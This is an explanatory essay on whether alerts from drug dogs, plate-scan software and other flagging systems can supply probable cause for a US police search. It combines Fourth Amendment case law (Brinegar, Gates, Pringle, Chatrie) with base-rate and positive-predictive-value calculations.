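# Probable cause and algorithmic alerts: how accurate a flagging system must be before its alert can justify a search

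## What probable cause means and what it permits

Probable cause is the level of justification that police in the United States need for most searches and every arrest. The requirement comes from the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. Officers have traditionally met it with things they saw, the word of a victim or witness, or a tip from an informant. Increasingly, the first reason for suspicion is an alert, meaning any signal from a dog, device or algorithm that marks a person, place, vehicle or file as suspect.

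In September 2025 an officer pulled over Grace Knowles, of northern Virginia, as she drove from New Orleans toward Florida. He said she had stayed too long in the left lane, and later told her that a scan of her license plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". Suppose she had then refused to let him search her locked trunk, and the scan was his only evidence. Could he lawfully have opened it?

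The trunk is hypothetical, but Stanley (2026) reported the stop in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Knowles told Stanley that the officer doubted she had been in New Orleans because his system had no record of her plate there. He relaxed after she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. In *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, Greenwood (2026) summarized the ACLU's objection that police used to look up the movements of people they already suspected, but software can now identify people as suspects based on their movements.

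### Who decides, and when

The Fourth Amendment provides that "no Warrants shall issue, but upon probable cause", and requires a supporting oath and a particular description of what the police will search and seize. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), courts have interpreted the amendment to require that any search or seizure be reasonable, which ordinarily means police need a warrant based on probable cause, with some exceptions. A search occurs when the government gets information by physically intruding on a protected area, or when it violates an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

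Running a flagging system can itself be a search under that definition, which is a separate question from whether its alert justifies the next search. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from Google. Some eight weeks earlier, a Congressional Research Service survey of the cases found that federal courts had generally refused to extend similar protection to license plate records. Under those rulings, Knowles would have had little chance of successfully challenging the cameras. Nobody disputes, however, that opening her trunk is a search.

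Crespo's *Probable Cause Pluralism*, a 2020 article in the Yale Law Journal, distinguishes the moments at which someone must judge probable cause. At the roadside, the officer decides in real time, perhaps without consciously thinking of the legal test. If the police apply for a warrant, the officer sets out the facts in an affidavit (a sworn statement) and a magistrate decides before anyone searches. If they had no warrant, a judge decides afterward, usually because a defendant has asked the court to throw out the evidence. Nothing the officers learned during the search or later counts, so whether they found cocaine in the trunk does not affect whether the alert was good enough to justify searching it.

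A magistrate deciding whether there is probable cause may not simply ratify "the bare conclusions of others". The U.S. Supreme Court made this point in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), recalling two affidavits that had failed because they offered conclusions without facts. In one, an agent swore that he had cause to suspect, and did believe, that there was illegal liquor at a certain address. In the other, officers swore that a credible person had given them reliable information about heroin in a house. An affidavit that reports only that software marked a house as suspicious is much like these two, unless the officer adds something about how the software works and how often it is right.

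A court reviewing a search warrant checks only whether the magistrate had a "substantial basis" for finding probable cause. The U.S. Supreme Court defers to magistrates partly because, if judges scrutinized warrants too closely, police might stop applying for them and hope that the suspect's consent or some exception would cover the search. The Court also pointed out that many officials who issue warrants are neither lawyers nor judges and cannot follow every refinement of doctrine.

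### How the Supreme Court defines it

The classic definition comes from *Brinegar v. United States* (1949), a U.S. Supreme Court case about liquor. In March 1947 Malsed, a federal alcohol tax investigator, was parked beside a highway in Oklahoma, a dry state, about five miles from the Missouri line. Brinegar drove past, heading away from Missouri, where liquor was legal. Malsed had arrested him for hauling liquor about five months earlier, had seen him loading liquor in Joplin, Missouri, at least twice in the past six months, and thought the car looked weighed down. Malsed and another agent chased him, forced him to the side of the road and asked how much liquor he had. He said, "Not too much." The trial judge thought the agents had no probable cause until that answer. On the same undisputed facts, the Supreme Court held that they had it before he answered.

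Under the Court's definition, officers have probable cause when the facts they know, and of which they have "reasonably trustworthy information", would lead a person of reasonable caution to believe that someone has committed or is committing an offense. This requires more than bare suspicion but less than the evidence needed to convict. Officers may be mistaken, provided the mistake is reasonable. For algorithmic alerts, the important words are "reasonably trustworthy", because an alert is information from a source whose track record someone could, at least in principle, check.

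*Brinegar* also settled that evidence can support probable cause even if a jury could not hear it. The trial judge considered Malsed's earlier arrest of Brinegar when he ruled on the search but kept it from the jury, and the U.S. Supreme Court approved both rulings. An alert can therefore count toward probable cause even if a court would never admit it as proof of guilt.

In *Gates*, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois received an anonymous letter on May 3, 1978 about a married couple, Lance and Susan Gates. The writer claimed that Susan would drive their car to Florida that day, that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back with the trunk full of drugs, and that they had more than $100,000 worth of drugs in their basement. A detective learned that Lance had a reservation on a May 5 flight. Federal agents watched him take it, spend the night in a motel room registered to Susan,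 and leave with a woman the next morning, heading north in a car with Illinois plates. A judge issued a warrant to search the couple's car and house, and police found marijuana in the trunk and more contraband at home.

The Illinois courts suppressed the evidence under a "two-pronged test", which required police to show separately how an informant knew the information and why the informant should be believed. The U.S. Supreme Court replaced that test with the "totality of the circumstances". Under this approach, a magistrate weighs everything in the affidavit together, so strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. The magistrate then makes a practical, common-sense decision about whether there is a "fair probability" that a search of a particular place will turn up contraband or evidence of a crime.

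The justices thought the letter alone would not have been enough, because it contained almost nothing to show that the writer was honest or how the writer got the information. It became sufficient once police corroborated it, meaning they independently obtained evidence that pointed the same way. All of that evidence was innocent on its face, since plenty of people fly to Florida and drive home, but the Court held that the question is how much suspicion attaches to an act, innocent or not. The source also did not have to be infallible. The writer had predicted that Susan Gates would fly back, but she drove.

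That reasoning gives limited support to travel-pattern software, whose data consists entirely of lawful driving. The trip to Florida was telling because someone had described it before it happened, including plans that a stranger could not easily have guessed. When software flags a route that a driver has already taken, an officer has no prediction to confirm, and the innocent driving is the only basis for suspicion.

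Probable cause is deliberately vague. The U.S. Supreme Court calls it a "fluid concept" that does not reduce to a neat set of rules. Crespo objects that judges who have only common sense to go by will decide like cases differently and will find it hard to resist police claims of urgent need. He concedes that encounters between police and civilians vary so much that a tidy rule would often give bad answers. He proposes letting the term cover several methods, so that judges could assess some evidence statistically and weigh other evidence as a whole, as a story. Alerts with a known error rate are an obvious candidate for the statistical method. The Court has declined to set a numerical threshold, and scholars and judges still dispute whether one exists.

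### Weaker and stronger standards

Reasonable suspicion, which dates from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), is a lower standard than probable cause. It requires "specific and articulable facts", a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court repeats in *Case v. Montana* (2026), and it permits a brief stop to investigate but not a full arrest, which requires probable cause. If the officer also has good reason to think the person is "armed and presently dangerous", Chief Justice Earl Warren's words in the National Constitution Center's *Terry v. Ohio*, the officer may pat the person down for weapons but may not conduct a general search. Justia's *Detention Short of Arrest* explains that an officer who feels an object that is plainly contraband may seize it, but may not keep searching to find out whether an object is contraband.

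So an alert that is too weak to justify searching a trunk may still justify holding a driver for a few minutes of questions. Often the police do not need the alert to make the stop. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), they may stop any driver they have probable cause to believe has committed a traffic violation, whatever their real motive. If Knowles did linger in the left lane, the stop was probably lawful on that ground, and a court could uphold it without considering the software.

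Probable cause is a lower standard than those used at trial. Most civil cases are decided on "more likely than not", and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Gates* that such finely tuned standards have no place in a magistrate's decision, and that a "substantial chance" of criminal activity is enough. This seems to mean that police can have probable cause for a belief that is more likely false than true, although the Court did not say so directly. In *Brinegar*, the Court reasoned that officers have to act while a situation is still ambiguous, and could seldom act at all if they first needed the proof required at trial.

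The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in January 2026 that police do not need probable cause to enter a home in an emergency. William Case, of Montana, had told his former girlfriend by phone that he was going to kill himself. She heard a pop, then nothing. Officers looked through his windows, saw an empty holster and what they took for a suicide note, and went in without a warrant. The Court said that probable cause applies to criminal investigations, and that the officers instead needed "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside was in serious danger. A sensor alert that a person is lying injured in a house would presumably fall under that test, and it would allow officers to do only what the emergency requires.

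### A place to search, a person to arrest

Probable cause requires facts that give reason to believe, for an arrest, that the person has committed or is committing a crime or, for a search, that evidence will be found in the place to be searched. Crespo takes both standards from a 2009 Supreme Court case about the search of a schoolgirl. An alert can meet either standard without meeting the other.

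If software finds a good match between a face in a store's video and a driver's license photo, the match points to the thief but is not evidence of where the stolen goods are now. Police who want to search the suspect's apartment need some further reason to expect the goods there. A gunshot alarm may give officers some reason to search a particular backyard for shell casings, but it does not identify the shooter or make a passerby more of a suspect than anyone else nearby.

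Sometimes the same facts justify both a search and an arrest. Brinegar's crime was having the liquor in the car, so the facts that justified the search nearly justified the arrest too. In *Gates*, the police needed probable cause to search both a house and a car, and nobody had seen drugs in either. The U.S. Supreme Court found probable cause for the house by inferring that a letter writer who was right about an unusual journey was probably also right about the drugs in the basement.

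### Cars

In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court decided that police may search a car without a warrant, but only if they have probable cause. The usual explanation is that the car could be driven away before they got a warrant. In *United States v. Ross* (1982), the Court added that the search may extend to any part of the vehicle that could hold what the officers are looking for, including a locked trunk. So if the officer had probable cause, neither Knowles's refusal nor the lack of a warrant would have made the search illegal.

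The case then depends on whether the plate scan amounted to probable cause, and the scan looks weak compared with the evidence in decided cases. In both *Carroll* and *Brinegar*, the agents recognized the driver as well as the car, knew from recent personal contact that the driver dealt in illegal liquor, and saw the car moving from a known source of supply toward a likely market. In *Brinegar*, the U.S. Supreme Court thought even those facts lay near the border between suspicion and probable cause, and it repeated *Carroll*'s warning that it would be "intolerable and unreasonable" to let agents stop every car on the chance of finding liquor. Knowles's officer had only a route and an unexplained judgment about it. A court seems unlikely to find that sufficient unless someone could show that drivers with such routes very often carry contraband.

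The exception also lets the officer who receives an alert decide whether it justifies searching a car. A judge sees the alert only if a case follows, whereas a magistrate ordinarily reads about it before police search a house.

### When probable cause was missing

The main remedy for an unlawful search is suppression, which bars the prosecution from using what the police found. It helps only people against whom the police found something. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting in *Brinegar*, wrote that there must be many unlawful searches of innocent people that turn up nothing, lead to no arrest, and never come before a court. Judges can protect those people only indirectly, by excluding evidence against defendants who are frequently guilty. When an alert prompts the search, the cases that reach a judge are mostly those in which the alert was right, so a judge who relied on courtroom experience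 would think the system more accurate than it is.

Even a successful challenge to a warrant may not keep the evidence out. Under *United States v. Leon* (1984), courts do not exclude evidence that police obtained in good-faith reliance on a warrant, even if a judge later finds the warrant defective. In *Chatrie*, police investigating a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union got a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 meters around that time, which led them to Okello Chatrie's name. The trial judge found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The Supreme Court left the lower court to decide whether probable cause supported each step. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a post from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, predicts that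 Chatrie will lose under the good-faith exception regardless of that decision. Courts can also rule on good faith without deciding whether the evidence behind a warrant was sufficient, which can leave the law on a new kind of alert unsettled for years.

*Leon* is about warrants, so it does little for an officer who searches a trunk without one. A related rule covers faulty records. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man because a neighboring county's database listed a warrant that had been recalled months before. The Court refused to suppress the drugs and gun found on him and in his truck, because the error came from isolated negligence. It left room for a different result where the mistakes are systemic or reckless.

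The good-faith exception does not cover an officer who misleads the magistrate. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant is entitled to a hearing after making a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement in the affidavit, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the finding of probable cause depended on it. If the defendant proves this at the hearing, the judge disregards the false statement. If the rest of the affidavit does not establish probable cause, the warrant is void and the evidence is suppressed. Most lower courts apply the same rule to important omissions. An officer therefore risks losing the evidence by describing a software match as an eyewitness identification, or by leaving out that a system is known to him to be usually wrong, but not by being honestly unaware of its error rate.

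People whom the police searched or arrested without probable cause can also sue for damages, which is the only remedy for those on whom police found nothing. Individual officers have a strong defense in qualified immunity, which makes them liable only if they violated a right so clearly established that any reasonable officer would have known of it. That is hard to show when courts have rarely ruled on a type of alert. Counties and cities cannot claim this immunity, but a plaintiff must prove that their own policy or custom caused the violation. One such suit succeeded on September 28, 2026, when a federal jury in San Antonio found Bexar County, Texas, liable for an unconstitutional traffic-stop scheme that relied on mass surveillance of drivers, according to the Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026).

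## How an alert changes the probability: base rates and false alarms

The strength of a plate scan like the one in Grace Knowles's case as evidence depends on how often the drivers it flags are carrying something illegal. Three numbers determine how often any alert is correct.

The base rate is the share of all inspected cases in which the evidence sought is present, whether or not the system alerts. Sensitivity is the share of guilty cases that trigger an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that do. Together, these three figures determine the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. Of these figures, PPV comes closest to measuring what matters for probable cause.

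### Counting cars

Suppose police stop 1,000 cars at random and walk a drug dog around each one. Drugs are in 2% of the cars, and the dog alerts on 90% of cars that contain drugs and 10% of cars that do not. It therefore alerts on 18 of the 20 cars with drugs and 98 of the 980 cars without them.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with drugs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clean cars | 98 | 882 | 980 |
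| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The dog alerted 116 times and was right 18 times, so its PPV is 18/116, or about 16%. Officers who searched every car it alerted to would search more than five innocent drivers for each guilty one.

The result does not depend on the number of cars. Call the base rate p, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f. Out of N cars, p·N contain drugs, and the dog alerts on s·p·N of them. The other (1 − p)·N are clean, and the dog alerts on f·(1 − p)·N of them. Divide the correct alerts by all the alerts, and N cancels:

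PPV = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

The example is close to one used by the law professor Richard Myers, whose *Detector Dogs and Probable Cause* (2006) argued that even a well-trained dog's alert cannot amount to probable cause by itself. According to *How Even a 'Well-Trained Narcotics Detection Dog' Can Be Wrong 84 Percent*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the dog in his example missed only 5% of cars carrying drugs, and its PPV was still about 16%. The dog's higher sensitivity barely raises the PPV because so few cars carry drugs.

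### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The same calculation is easier in odds. Before the dog does anything, the odds that a car contains drugs are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which for this dog is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. To get the odds after an alert, multiply:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × s/f

That gives 9 to 49, or 9 chances in 58, which is again about 16%.

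Working in odds separates the dog's accuracy from the situation in which police use it. If its two error rates stay the same, the dog's likelihood ratio is 9 both at a random checkpoint and outside a known drug house, and only the starting odds differ. An alert with a likelihood ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence, because the system alerts on the innocent as often as on the guilty.

Goldberg's 2013 law review article, *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry*, recommends the likelihood ratio as the measure of how much an alert proves. She mistakenly writes that a ratio of two makes drugs twice as likely as they would be with no alert. A ratio of two actually doubles the odds from before the dog sniffed. Her example is a dog that never misses drugs but also alerts on half of all clean cars. If that dog stays silent, the chance of drugs is zero, not half the chance after an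 alert.

### Why "99% accurate" settles nothing

Accuracy usually means the share of all cases that a system gets right. The dog at the checkpoint was right about 18 cars with drugs and 882 clean ones out of 1,000, so it was 90% accurate. A dog that never alerted would have been 98% accurate, because 980 of the cars were clean. If police are looking for something that one person in 10,000 has, a device that never alerts is 99.99% accurate.

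Overall accuracy can be misleading when the event being predicted is rare. In 1884 John Finley of the U.S. Army Signal Corps began issuing tornado forecasts and claimed to be right at least 95.6% of the time. According to CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching example from an Australian weather research center, 100 of his 2,803 forecasts predicted a tornado, and 28 of those were right. His overall accuracy was 96.6%, but a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's warnings were still informative, because a tornado followed 28% of them, while tornadoes occurred in fewer than 2% of all cases. The Army ended the program in 1887 because it believed such predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*.

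A vendor might use "99% accurate" in the more useful sense that the device alerts on 99% of the guilty and only 1% of the innocent. Its likelihood ratio is then 99, which is very good. About 67% of the device's alerts are right when the base rate is 2%, but only about 1% are right when it is one in 10,000.

Researchers who evaluate risk scores often report a different figure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen guilty person higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, objects that the AUC stays the same as positive cases become rarer, while the PPV falls. He estimates that when a tool has an AUC of 0.70, its flags are right about 70% of the time if half the people it assesses are positive cases, about 25% if a tenth are, and about 10% if 3% are. The problem is familiar in machine learning,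 where PPV is called precision. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) derives the same formula and concludes that precision falls sharply for rare events, even when accuracy looks good, unless the model produces far fewer false positives.

### Two error rates that sound alike

The share of clean cars that trigger an alert is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are wrong. At the checkpoint, the dog alerted on 98 of the 980 clean cars, or 10%. Those 98 false alerts made up 84% of its 116 alerts.

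Even explanations of the problem confuse the share of alerts that are wrong with the share of clean cars that trigger an alert. Reason describes Myers's dog as wrong 10% of the time when it alerts. If that were true on the road, 90% of its alerts would be right and Myers would have had no grounds for complaint. His 16% figure follows only if the dog alerts on 10% of clean cars.

The description would, however, be accurate in a training yard where half the cars contain drugs. With 1,000 cars there, a dog with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate would give 450 correct alerts and 50 wrong ones, so 10% of its alerts would be wrong. Someone who knows a device only from its tests can easily assume that the same 10% applies on a highway.

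Using the wrong denominator causes errors in court too. In a federal case in Florida, an investigator testified that almost 30% of a dog's alerts had turned up no drugs. Goldberg shows that the correct figure was 44%, since no drugs were found after 25 of the 57 alerts. The lower figure came from dividing by all 89 sniffs, including those on which the dog did not alert.

Psychologists call the underlying mistake base rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the usual medical example, a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive do. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that judges and legislators in the European Union have struggled to account for the same problem in dealing with mass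 surveillance.

### How low the false-positive rate must be

The formula also works in reverse. Choose the PPV that an alert ought to have, call it t, and solve for the highest false-positive rate that achieves it:

f = s·p·(1 − t) / (t·(1 − p))

Probable cause has no official number, so the table below uses two possible thresholds: 50%, as in most civil trials, and 30%, for readers who think a "fair probability" can be well below 50%. Sensitivity is 90% throughout.

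| Base rate | Highest false-positive rate for a PPV of 30% | Highest false-positive rate for a PPV of 50% | Likelihood ratio needed for a PPV of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 11% | 4.7% | 19 |
| 2% | 4.3% | 1.8% | 49 |
| 1% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.21% | 0.09% | 999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.021% | 0.009% | 9,999 |

At a base rate of 2%, the dog's false-positive rate of 10% is more than twice the limit for a PPV of 30% and more than five times the limit for 50%. It would be low enough for a PPV of 30% only if at least about one car in 22 contained drugs. Even if the dog never missed drugs, the limit for a PPV of 30% at a 2% base rate would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%.

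When the target is very rare, a flagging system needs an extremely low false-positive rate for its alerts to justify a search. Goldberg imagines Bandit, a dog that alerts on every car with cocaine and on only two out of every 1,000 cars without it. If one car in 10,000 contains cocaine, Bandit gives about 20 false alerts for every correct one, so a flagged car has about a 5% chance of containing cocaine. Goldberg thinks that 5% cannot be probable cause. Bandit's false-positive rate would have to be about ten times lower for a flagged car to have even a 30% chance of containing cocaine.

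It would also be hard to show that a device met such a limit. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a tester who sees no false alarms in n clean cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.021%, the tester would need to test more than 14,000 clean cars without a false alarm.

Pollanen applies the same inequality to the risk scores American courts use to decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. If 3% of defendants would commit a violent felony on release, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. He estimates that existing tools have likelihood ratios between 2 and 6.

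He also warns that one device can have different false-positive rates for different groups. In his invented example, a tool counts ten risk markers, such as earlier arrests, and heavier policing leaves innocent people in one neighborhood with more of those markers than innocent people in another. In both groups, 3% of people would go on to offend, and the tool catches the same share of offenders. The false-positive rate is 1.1% in the lightly policed group and 14.8% in the heavily policed one, so the PPV falls from 64% to 11%. The model is simple, but the effect is plausible for any software that treats contact with the police as a sign of guilt, and a single average false-positive rate would hide it.

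### A detector that flags nearly everyone

High sensitivity is easy to achieve, because a device that alerts on everyone never misses. A scanner might alert on 90% of people carrying a weapon and 80% of everyone else, at an entrance where 5% of people carry one. Out of 1,000 people, it would flag 45 of the 50 carriers and 760 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 805 alerts would be right, so an alert would raise the probability that a person is carrying a weapon from 5% to 5.6%, with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 (90% divided by 80%).

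The seller could truthfully say that the scanner catches nine out of ten weapons, but the absence of an alert is more informative than an alert. Of the 195 people the scanner doesn't flag, five are carrying weapons, so not being flagged cuts the probability that a person is armed roughly in half, to 2.6%.

A detector like this can still have a high success rate if police use it only on people who are probably guilty. In *United States of America v. Larry Bentley*, Chief Judge Wood (2015) described an Illinois police dog named Lex that alerted on 93% of the vehicles it sniffed, and whose alerts led to drugs 59.5% of the time. If officers found whatever drugs were there, between 55% and 62% of all the vehicles Lex sniffed contained drugs. An alert therefore raised the probability of drugs by at most about four percentage points, and the success rate mostly reflected the officers' choice of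 which drivers to investigate.

### Suspicion before the alert

The base rate is the share of guilty people among those the police inspect, so it depends on how the police choose whom to inspect. Myers considers an officer who brings out the dog only after noticing other signs of drug dealing, and whose suspicions are right 30% of the time. The starting odds are then 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 49. Multiplying by the dog's likelihood ratio of 9 gives odds of 27 to 7, or a 79% chance that the car contains drugs. Myers regards that as clearly probable cause. He would require reasonable suspicion in addition to the alert, whether the officer forms that suspicion before or after the sniff.

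*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the U.S. government, considers a lie detector test that catches half of the people who are lying. If investigators give the test to criminal suspects who, on other evidence, have a 50% chance of being guilty, 81% of those who fail are guilty. If agencies use it to screen employees of whom one in 1,000 is a spy, 0.4% of those who fail are spies. The Council's committee found that the base rate affected the results far more than either the accuracy of the test or the threshold for failing it.

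The base rate is often unknown, and nobody can measure exactly how much a driver's nervousness adds to it. Goldberg proposes that police record the result of each alert in the field. The share of alerts that lead to contraband directly measures the PPV, and it already reflects the officers' skill in choosing whom to inspect and any mistakes in handling the device.

Field records are easy to misuse in two ways. If a dog's 80% success rate comes from stops where the driver was already behaving suspiciously, an officer cannot cite the 80% and then count the driver's suspicious behavior as additional evidence, because the 80% already reflects it. The 80% also doesn't apply to cars stopped at random. Goldberg also asks how finely police should divide the data, for instance whether they can pool alerts on middle-aged men in Central Park with alerts on young people on the Upper West Side. She suggests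 that courts give more weight to more specific records, which is sensible but leaves a lot to the judge's discretion.

Bambauer (2013), in *Defending the Dog*, replies to critics like Myers that all probable cause is a matter of probability. Some people who pace nervously with bloodshot eyes are innocent, so those signs have an error rate too, though police seldom calculate it. She cites research in which officers with search warrants for drugs found them between 38% and 61% of the time, and argues that it is inconsistent to condemn dogs for errors that ordinary police work also makes. This is a fair point about dogs whose success rate falls in that range, but it does not apply to the dog at the random checkpoint, whose alerts are right 16% of the time. Bambauer also notes that a dog can alert several times a day, whereas officers build a traditional case slowly, so even a very good dog can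 increase the number of fruitless searches. She would have each department set a maximum for fruitless searches in advance.

### Where to set the threshold

Most modern systems calculate a score, and someone chooses the score at which the system alerts. Lowering this threshold catches more guilty people but also flags more innocent ones. Vendors and police agencies usually choose the threshold out of public view, according to Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*. The article describes a camera system that mistook a Baltimore student's bag of chips for a gun in October 2025, after which police handcuffed and searched him.

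The National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the report on lie detectors, shows how much the threshold matters. It assumes a test with an AUC of 0.90, which the committee thought was more accurate than any polygraph would be in the field. If one person in 1,000 is guilty and the threshold is low enough to catch 80% of the guilty, the test flags 208 innocent people for each guilty one. A stricter threshold that catches 50% of the guilty reduces that number to 70. One that catches 20% reduces it to 20, but fewer than 5% of the alerts are correct even then.

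When one person in ten is guilty, the same three thresholds give PPVs of about 34%, 61% and 85%. So an agency with a good test and a fairly high base rate can make its alerts reliable if it accepts missing most offenders. At low base rates, the alerts may be unreliable even then.

Strict thresholds also carry a risk, because people trust a pass. The committee thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, would probably have passed three polygraph tests in that time under a threshold like the one the bureau was using.

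The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alert. If a guard will only look again at the camera image, 20 false alarms for each real gun may be tolerable. But an officer who points a weapon at someone or searches him because of the same alert may be relying on a threshold chosen only for that second look.

Rescaling a system's scores does not make its alerts stronger evidence. A company can adjust its software so that 70% of the people who score 70% are guilty. But Pollanen proves that if the adjustment keeps everyone in the same order, and the cutoff is rescaled with the scores, the system flags the same people as before, so its sensitivity, false-positive rate and likelihood ratio do not change. The adjustment is also specific to a base rate, so a score that is right 70% of the time among suspects will be right much less often among passersby.

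### When a second test helps

If one alert is not enough, police can test again. Suppose a second dog checks the 116 cars that the first dog flagged, with the same error rates and with mistakes independent of the first dog's. It alerts on about 16 of the 18 drug cars and 10 of the 98 clean ones, so about 62% of the cars with two alerts contain drugs. Each independent alert multiplies the odds that a car contains drugs by 9, from 1 to 49 before any alert to 9 to 49 after one and 81 to 49 after two. A third independent alert would raise the probability to about 94%.

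The calculation fails when the two dogs make mistakes for the same reason. Suppose that half of the first dog's 98 false alarms came from cars that had carried drugs the week before, and that any dog would react to the lingering smell. The second dog alerts on all 49 of those cars, on about five of the other 49 clean cars, and on 16 of the drug cars. Only 23% of the cars with two alerts then contain drugs. If every false alarm had such a cause, the second dog's alert would add no evidence.

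Some experiments suggest that dogs pick up cues from their handlers. If they do, Bambauer concedes, their alerts are not independent of the officer's suspicion. Myers calculates 79% by assuming that the two are independent. If the officer's suspicion made the dog alert, the probability stays at 30%.

Software that adds up many small signs of suspicion raises both issues. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators, such as having been at a particular place, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, and so matches five on average. Because any 15 of the 1,000 will trigger an alert, the system flags about 226 innocent people per million. The chance of an innocent person matching 15 indicators chosen in advance is about one in 30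 decillion, which would look like proof of guilt but doesn't apply to this system. If one person in 10,000 is guilty and the system flags 90% of the guilty, only about 28% of its alerts are right.

That calculation treats the indicators as independent, which favors the system. Pollanen shows that correlated indicators act like a smaller number of independent ones, so the system's alerts are weaker evidence. For example, a car that passes one license plate camera on an interstate will probably pass the next few, so five sightings on one trip are close to a single piece of evidence about where the driver went.

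## Whether probable cause has a number

Suppose police records showed that officers found contraband in 35% of the cars they searched because of the software that flagged Grace Knowles's plate. That PPV is more than twice that of the dog at the checkpoint, but nearly two out of three flagged drivers would still be innocent. American law has no agreed answer on whether 35% is enough to justify opening a trunk.

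### What the Supreme Court has said

Most scholars take the rejection of "finely tuned" standards in *Gates* to mean that the required probability is below 50%. Crespo thinks they read too much into it, because the Court declined to adopt any figure and the "substantial chance" it asked for could still be above 50%.

In *Texas v. Brown* (1983), Justice William Rehnquist, writing for himself and three others, said more explicitly that an officer's belief need not be "more likely true than false". A Fort Worth officer had stopped Clifford Brown at a driver's license checkpoint in 1979 and seen a knotted party balloon fall from his hand. The officer knew from earlier arrests that narcotics often came in such balloons, and he could see small vials, loose white powder and more balloons in the glove compartment. He took the balloon, which contained heroin. All nine justices agreed that the seizure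 was lawful.

The other five justices agreed only with the result, so no majority endorsed that sentence. The case did not depend on it either. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for three of the five, thought a balloon like this might have no use except to carry drugs, in which case seeing it was almost as good as seeing the heroin. If he was right, the chance that Maples had found drugs was far above 50%.

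Lower courts have often repeated Rehnquist's sentence as if it were settled law. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals did so in 1999, and *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) quotes its admission that it is hard to see how cause can be "probable" if the belief is not. Even if Rehnquist was right, he ruled out only a requirement of more than 50%. He did not say how far below 50% the probability could be, so his sentence leaves open whether an alert that is right 35% of the time can justify a search.

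### Three men and five bags of cocaine

The facts of *Maryland v. Pringle*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2003, lend themselves to a probability calculation. In August 1999, an officer in Baltimore County stopped a car for speeding. Donte Partlow, the owner, was driving, with Joseph Pringle beside him and Otis Smith in the back. Partlow agreed to a search, and the officer found $763 in the glove compartment and five small bags of cocaine behind the back-seat armrest. None of the men would say who owned the drugs or the money, so the officer arrested all three. Pringle confessed later that day and received a ten-year sentence without parole. Maryland's highest court threw out his conviction, reasoning that no specific facts showed he knew about the cocaine or controlled it.

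The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that a reasonable officer could infer that "any or all three" of the men knew about the cocaine and controlled it, so there was probable cause to arrest Pringle. The Court also described probable cause as "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages".

If exactly one of the three men owned the drugs, and nothing pointed to one more than another, there was a one in three chance that it was Pringle. On that reading, the Court approved an arrest on a 33% probability, so a search based on an alert that is right 35% of the time should also be lawful.

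But the men may have been in it together. Call the chance that all three shared the drugs q, and assume that otherwise one of them, equally likely to be any of the three, was the sole owner. The chance that Pringle was guilty is then

q + (1 − q)/3

The probability that any one of the three men was guilty is 33% if there was no chance they were partners, 50% if that chance was 25%, and 67% if it was 50%. Anyone who puts the chance above 25% can therefore approve of the arrest and still insist that probable cause means more likely than not. The Court gave some support to this reading. It contrasted the small car with the public tavern in *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), where police with a warrant to search the bar could not search every customer, and it noted that people traveling together in a car are often engaged in a common enterprise. But an earlier passenger might have left the bags behind,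 and that possibility lowers the figure for everyone in the car.

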